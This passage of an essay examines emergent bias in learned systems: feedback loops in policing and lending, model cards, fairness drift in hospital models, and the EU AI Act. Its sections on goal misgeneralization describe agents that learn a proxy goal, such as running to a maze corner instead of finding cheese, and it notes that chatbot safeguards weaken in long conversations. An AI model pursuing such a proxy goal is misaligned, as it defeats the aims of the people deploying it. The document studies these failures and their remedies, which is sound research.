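*Tailored to you* (2026), a Google DeepMind study, covers only half of the loop, the model's influence on its users. In the study, 992 people asked language models for advice daily for five days, with or without personalised answers. Several changes in how they interacted with the models came mainly from repeated use rather than personalisation. The study does not show whether such changes later affect the models.

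### Who is treated unfairly?

Many of these loops do harm, but only some of them are biased in Friedman and Nissenbaum's sense.

| Case | Who loses out | Unfair to a group? |
|---|---|---|
| Time-sharing scheduler | People with long jobs who don't know the trick | Yes, if newcomers are systematically less likely to know it |
| Loans | Borrowers whose higher interest rate makes them default | Arguably |
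| Patrols | Residents of the over-patrolled district | Yes |
| Monsters and trees | No people | No |
| Sleep reminders | Users who stay up later | Not shown |
| Purchases in the retail simulation | Sellers of items that the loop pushes aside | Possibly |
| Variety of concepts in chatbot messages | Perhaps people with uncommon views | Not shown |

Patrols are the clearest case. People in the over-patrolled district are more likely to be caught for the same conduct, and their address doesn't justify the difference. If the starting records reflect past unequal policing, the loop carries preexisting bias forward. If the records start out equal and chance drives them apart, the bias is fully emergent, because it did not exist before the department used the system.

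The loans are harder to judge. Borrowers who have missed a payment would default more often even without the model's influence, so the bank has some reason to charge them more. But part of their risk comes from the bank's interest rate, and it is hard to justify charging them for that part. If seasonal workers miss payments more often, they will bear more of this cost than other borrowers.

Dobbe and colleagues point out that situations with identical statistics can call for completely different judgements about fairness. A district may account for 90 percent of recorded crimes because 90 percent of crimes happen there, or because it gets 90 percent of the patrols. An auditor couldn't tell which from the crime records alone, and would also need to know where officers patrolled.

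## Do the remedies proposed in 1996 work for learned systems?

Friedman and Nissenbaum recommend three ways of dealing with emergent bias:

- Designers should anticipate the probable contexts of use and design for them.
- Where they can't do this, they should state which contexts a system is fit for, somewhere users will notice.
- If bias appears anyway, the people responsible for the system should act, as those running the resident match did when they let couples rank pairs of jobs.

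Developers of learned systems have a counterpart for each remedy proposed in 1996. They vary the training data, publish documents about a system's intended use, and monitor and retrain the system after release.

### Anticipating contexts with varied training data

A programmer prepares a written program for a new context by adding a rule, while the developers of a learned system add training examples, and a few may not be enough. Moving the coin in 2 percent of training levels greatly improved the CoinRun agent, but *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* found that some other games need a larger share of altered levels, and explains why.

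Suppose developers train agents to find cheese in 1,000 mazes. The cheese is in the top left corner in 990 of them, and reaching it earns a reward of 1. One agent always runs to the corner. Another looks for the cheese but fails 1 percent of the time, wherever the cheese is. The last column of the table gives each agent's largest *regret*, which is the best possible agent's expected reward in a maze minus this agent's expected reward.

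| Agent | Reward with cheese in the corner | Reward with cheese elsewhere | Average in training | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs to the corner | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Looks for the cheese | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

Standard training maximises the average reward, which is the same for both agents during training. But if the cheese is away from the corner in nine out of ten mazes after deployment, the first agent's average falls to 0.10 while the second's stays at 0.99.

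The paper proves a general version of this. Let α be the share of training levels in which following the proxy costs the agent reward, and scale rewards to lie between 0 and 1. An agent that follows the proxy everywhere then falls short of the best average by at most α. Training rarely finds the exact optimum, so suppose it stops somewhere within ε of it. If

α ≤ ε

then training can stop at an agent that follows the proxy. The proof shows that this can happen, but not how often, because it leaves out the network's inductive biases.

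*Minimax regret* training instead aims to minimise the agent's largest regret in any level. One can picture an adversary that picks the levels. As long as the agent ignores the cheese, the adversary causes the most regret by moving the cheese away from the corner, so the agent has to practise on the mazes it gets wrong. In use, an agent within ε of the minimax optimum falls short by at most ε on average, on any mix of levels the adversary could have picked.

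The adversary looks for high regret, not just low reward, and the difference matters when a maze can't be solved. If walls seal off the cheese, every agent scores zero. An adversary looking for low reward would keep choosing that maze, and the agent would learn nothing from it. The maze's regret is also zero, since no agent could do better, so an adversary looking for high regret would ignore it.

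Barrainkua and colleagues describe a similar idea in fairness research, "mini-max" methods, which try to reduce the error of whichever group currently has the highest error. These methods can run into the sealed-maze problem if one group's outcomes are harder to predict for reasons no model could overcome. Subtracting each group's lowest achievable error would help, but developers would have to estimate it.

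The minimax paper tested its idea in three simple grid games. The share of training levels that separated the goal from the proxy ranged from 0.001 to 10 percent. The researchers compared *domain randomization*, which draws levels from a fixed distribution and maximises average reward, with two methods that aim for minimax regret. One stores the levels with the highest regret and replays them. The other also edits stored levels to create similar ones.

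In two of the games, agents trained with domain randomization learned the wrong goal unless at least about 10 percent of levels separated the goal from the proxy. In the third game, where the cheese usually lay on a dish, 1 percent was enough. In the game with the cheese in the corner, both regret-based methods avoided the wrong goal at 1 percent, and some versions did so at even lower percentages.

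These methods require the score that the best possible agent would get in each level. The researchers could calculate this exactly for their games, and the editing method then worked at every share above zero that they tried. In more complicated settings, developers would have to estimate it, for example from the agent's best score so far in that level. With this estimate, the editing method did worse than domain randomization in a game with keys and chests. The levels that separated the goals had few chests, so the agent seldom got a high score there by chance. Its best score was therefore a poor estimate of the best possible one, and the adversary tended to miss those levels.

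The guarantee also covers only levels that the adversary can produce. When no training level separated the goal from the proxy, the editing method could still succeed, but only if its edits could create such levels. Developers don't have to know what the proxy is, and they no longer have to guess which cheese positions will cause trouble. But someone has to build a generator that can move the cheese and still give the correct reward, and to do that they have to realise that the position may vary. In the resident match, the equivalent would have been realising that one applicant's preferences could depend on another's job.

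Shah and colleagues doubt that developers can anticipate all the variation that matters. Besides the absence of a pandemic, there are always many other features that stay fixed during training. Their examples include the absence of a major world war, cheap and plentiful clean water in developed countries, and the fact that quantum computers have not replaced ordinary ones. Barrainkua and colleagues similarly call the possible contexts for language systems infinite.

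Participants in the CHI '95 workshop listed common grounds of bias, including handedness, age, height, disability, language, profession and literacy. They also recommended discussing a design early with everyone it affects. For payroll software, that means the employees it pays as well as the office staff who operate it. The list would have drawn attention to the cash machine's dependence on reading. It did not include marriage, so it would probably not have helped with the couples problem, though a discussion with medical students might have.

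Developers can also prepare for contexts they haven't foreseen. Shah and colleagues suggest training several models that all fit the data and referring a case to a person when the models disagree. If the system acts only when all the models agree, it may refer too many cases to be useful. It may also fail to refer cases it should, because the models can all make the same mistake, as the one-layer networks did on the parentheses task.

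### Stating what a system is for

As an example of stating a system's limits, Friedman and Nissenbaum say that the designers of an expert system that works well only for experts should say so prominently, perhaps on one of the opening screens. For a learned system, developers usually state such limits in a *model card*, a document published with the model. *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem* (2025) reproduces the prompts from Margaret Mitchell and colleagues' original proposal for model cards. The prompts cover a model's intended uses, intended users and out-of-scope uses, as well as factors that could affect performance, such as demographic groups and environmental conditions. A *system card* covers a whole product, such as a chatbot together with its filters, and a usage policy lists what people may not do with a model.

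A good model card could prevent some of the failures described earlier. If the retinal screening system's card stated the lighting and image quality it needed, a health service could check its clinics before installing it. A hospital in Colombia could see that the skin model's training data came from patients in two American states.

Many model cards have too little detail for this. According to *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), 67 percent of models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, have a card, and half of these cards have about 238 words or fewer. Popular models are better documented. *Learning From the Best* (2026) found text on intended use, limitations, risks or misuse in 12 of 18 cards for popular models.

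*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded open-weight foundation models, whose weights anyone can download.

| Found in the documentation | Models out of 500 |
|---|---|
| A model card of some kind | 498 |
| Safety-specific fields | 376 |
| A keyword on harmful bias or homogenization | 183 |
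| A usage policy | 106 |

The keyword count is generous, because one relevant word is enough to include a model. Chae and colleagues found that safety sections often consist of general disclaimers, such as that a model "may generate harmful content". These disclaimers don't explain how the model was tested or under what conditions its safeguards fail. They are about as useful as the Army's warning to Patriot users about "very long run times". Models with more downloads did not have more thorough documentation, so user demand doesn't seem to be improving the cards.

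*Human-aligned AI Model Cards with Weighted Hierarchy Architecture* (2025) found a similar imbalance in model cards, which commonly state a model's intended use but only sporadically cover out-of-scope uses, the conditions the model needs to operate, or fairness. Deployers need the missing information most, because it helps show whether the model is unsuitable for a particular clinic or neighbourhood.

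These studies examine what developers publish, not whether deployers read it. The closest evidence is about licences, which are easier to trace between projects. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) audited 1.6 million models and 140,000 software projects. When developers brought a model into an application, they removed restrictive clauses in 35.5 percent of cases by relicensing it under more permissive terms. This is only indirect evidence about model cards, since someone who drops a clause may still have read the card. But if developers drop binding terms this often, they probably drop advice about suitable users as well.

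Information about training data also gets lost. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) reports that only 7.1 percent of Hugging Face models declare their training datasets in their metadata. A lender may therefore be unable to check whether its applicants resemble the people in a model's training data.

Developers often can't enforce their statements either. Chae and colleagues point out that developers of downloadable models often have no practical way to monitor how people use them. Alibaba's Qwen models made up 19.2 percent of the 500, and neither their cards nor their licences mention the company's usage policy. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (2025) calls for ways to check whether users follow licence restrictions. Because "a restrictive license is not enforcement", *Don't Trust the Label* recommends that rights holders who need compliance rely on contracts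 or control access.

General-purpose models raise a further difficulty. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) includes a template in which developers state whether they tailored a model to specific tasks or built it as a general-purpose tool, but the "general-purpose" label excludes no uses. Usage policies mostly exclude deliberate misuse, whereas emergent bias usually affects people who are using a system as they are allowed to. For example, a ban on designing weapons does not help Swahili speakers who pay more than English speakers for the same sentence.

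A card for a general-purpose model can still describe the conditions under which the developers tested it, such as languages, kinds of users and conversation lengths. OpenAI's admission that ChatGPT's safeguards weaken in long conversations is useful in this way, but would be more useful if OpenAI specified how long. Chae and colleagues propose a "safety card" that would also list other models that influenced the model, such as those whose output developers used to train it. Someone adapting the model could then tell where its pattern of refusals might have come from.

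The deployer is better placed to state the purpose. A bank that turns a general model into a credit advisor knows who applies for its loans, and the model's developer doesn't. The bank can also put the statement where its staff and applicants will see it, as the 1996 article recommended, while a model card mainly reaches other developers.

### Monitoring and retraining

Developers can act on bias that appears after release only if they notice it. Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, studied how the fairness of medical models changes over time, using records of 1.74 million operations at US veterans' hospitals from 2013 to 2023. They trained models on the 2013 cases to predict whether a patient would die, return to hospital unexpectedly or get pneumonia within 30 days of surgery. They then tracked two versions of each model over the next ten years of records,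 one left unchanged and one updated.

They decided when to update by monitoring *calibration*, how well predicted risks match actual rates. Among patients with a predicted risk of 10 percent, for example, one in ten should have the complication. When calibration got worse for patients as a whole, their procedure adjusted the model using recent cases. Over the ten years, it updated the model for deaths twice, the one for pneumonia four times and the one for readmissions six times.

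The table shows what happened to the accuracy gaps that widened when the models stayed unchanged.

| Model | Groups compared | Gap with updates |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | Black and white patients | Remained, though accuracy improved for both groups |
| Readmission | Women and men | Returned to near its original size |
| Death | Women and men | Widened less |
| Pneumonia | Women and men | Little changed |

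Updating also widened a calibration gap between men and women that had been closing. The original pneumonia model's calibration stayed about the same for women but got worse for men, so the gap shrank. The updates improved calibration more for men, and in later years the updated model had a larger gap than the original.

Davis and colleagues think this probably happened because men were about 91 percent of the patients. A simplified example shows how an update can favour the majority. Suppose a model predicts a 10 percent risk for everyone. This is right for women, but men's risk has fallen to 8 percent. The overall rate is then

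0.91 × 8 + 0.09 × 10 = 8.18 percent

If an update lowers every prediction to 8.18 percent, the error for men falls from 2 points to 0.18, but the error for women rises from zero to 1.82. The average error falls from 1.82 points to about 0.33, so someone who monitored only the whole population would think the update had worked well.

Monitoring each group separately would reveal this, but someone still has to decide which gap matters. In the 2013 test data, the readmission model was right about 10 percentage points more often for women than for men. But among patients who would return to hospital, the share it identified was about 14 points lower for women. A hospital that uses the model to arrange extra care should probably give more weight to the second gap. A change in the accuracy gap alone wouldn't show whether women were getting worse treatment.

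The study can't show how long a shift goes unnoticed, because nobody knows exactly when each one began. Sudden shifts are easier to notice. Davis and colleagues mention a model for detecting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It produced 43 percent more alerts early in the coronavirus pandemic, and its operators temporarily disabled it.

Slow changes in a small group can take years to detect. Suppose a model predicts a 10 percent risk for a group whose actual risk has risen to 12 percent. With a standard statistical test at the 5 percent level, a hospital would need about 1,850 patients from that group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. If the hospital performs 5,000 operations a year and 91 percent of its patients are men, reaching that number takes about five months for men and over four years for women.

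This assumes that the hospital soon learns whether each prediction was right, as it does with complications that appear within 30 days. A lender may wait years to find out whether a borrower repays. If the system has influenced its own records, as in the policing model, retraining on them may preserve the bias.

Sometimes it may be right to stop using a system until someone understands the problem. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* uses the term *fairness drift* for performance that changes differently across groups, and raises the question of when a hospital should pause a tool because of it. The answer presumably depends on what would replace the tool. If doctors working without the tool have a larger performance gap between groups than the tool does, pausing it could make treatment less fair.

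### Repairing a wrong goal and keeping a record

Retraining is harder when a system has learned the wrong goal. Shah and colleagues point out that developers who detect the problem still have to work out how to change the system. In *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024) tried to correct an agent partway through its training. They used Langosco and colleagues' maze game, with the cheese always in or near the upper right corner.

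Two-thirds of the way through training, the researchers showed GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI language model, 300 of the agent's runs and asked how the training might fail to teach the right goal. In 80 percent of queries, it answered that the agent could not tell the cheese apart from its location. The researchers then ran the agent in mazes where the cheese could be anywhere, and had GPT-4 choose the better run in each of 1,800 pairs. They trained a *reward model* to predict these choices and used it to reward the agent for the rest of its training in the original mazes.

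They repeated this, letting the cheese appear in regions of different sizes around the corner. The corrected agents did better than ordinary ones for seven sizes and about as well for three others. The improvement was greatest at size 4. There was no improvement at size 1, because the cheese was always in the corner and even a perfect reward can't favour one goal over the other in those mazes.

GPT-4's diagnosis is encouraging, because it suggests that language models could help people list the features that stay fixed in training. But Langosco and colleagues had already described this flaw in a 2022 paper, and GPT-4 may have learned about it from its training data. A better test would use a flaw that nobody has described.

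Developers should also test a repaired agent with the old proxy present, because agents in Brown and Young's mazes could learn a second goal and still be drawn to features of the first. Brown and Young note that researchers know comparatively little about how successive stages of training shape an agent's behaviour in new settings.

The CHI '95 workshop proposed that developers keep records of biases as they do of bugs. Its participants expected developers to deal with some emergent biases only in later releases. In a hand-written program, an entry in the record can identify the faulty rule, and a programmer can fix the bias by changing that rule. A learned system usually has no single line to change, and the next training run may bring the bias back.

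An entry for a learned system should therefore include a test that developers can repeat on every new version. For the readmission model, the test could compare the share of returning patients it identifies among women and among men. Over time, such records would also help developers anticipate new contexts, because each entry on an emergent bias would describe something developers had assumed would stay the same. A hospital could use other hospitals' entries to check its own model before it harmed any patient.

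### The remedies in European law

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 makes versions of all three remedies legal duties for *high-risk* systems, which include many used in hiring, consumer credit and medical devices. Article 10 requires developers to use data that take account of the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting of the system's intended use, as far as its purpose requires. The developers of a skin model trained only on American patients would have to consider whether those data suited patients in Europe.

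Article 13 requires developers to supply instructions that state the system's intended purpose and, where appropriate, how well it performs for particular groups. Article 26 requires deployers to follow these instructions, so the instructions have more force than an ordinary model card. Under Article 72, developers must also collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime, which is called *post-market monitoring*. For systems that keep learning after release, Article 15 requires measures to keep biased outputs from feeding back into the system.

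The workshop suggested adding checks for bias to ISO 9000, a family of international quality standards, so that companies would make them a normal part of developing software. Article 17 of the AI Act likewise requires the developers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system that covers data management and post-market monitoring.

Article 10 refers to the setting developers intend, so it may not help when people use a system in a different one. Article 25 partly deals with this by giving the developer's duties to any company that gives an existing system a new, high-risk purpose, even if the original was a general-purpose model. A bank that turns a chatbot into a credit advisor would have to check the data, write the instructions and monitor the results, but it may struggle to check data that another company collected and never described.

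Rules for general-purpose models themselves are narrower. Chae and colleagues note that the AI Act and a 2025 Californian law require developers to disclose safety risks mainly for models trained with very large amounts of computation. The thresholds are 10²⁵ operations in Europe and 10²⁶ in California, so the rules leave out most of the smaller models that people download and adapt.

Most of the high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them, according to "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (*The National Law Review*, July 2026). The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products such as medical devices. They will cover systems already on the market only if someone significantly changes their design, apart from systems meant for public authorities, which have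 a later deadline. The exemption for unchanged systems fits emergent bias badly, because a system can become unfair without any change to its design. A private lender could keep using an old credit advisor after its applicants had changed completely, and the new duties would not apply.
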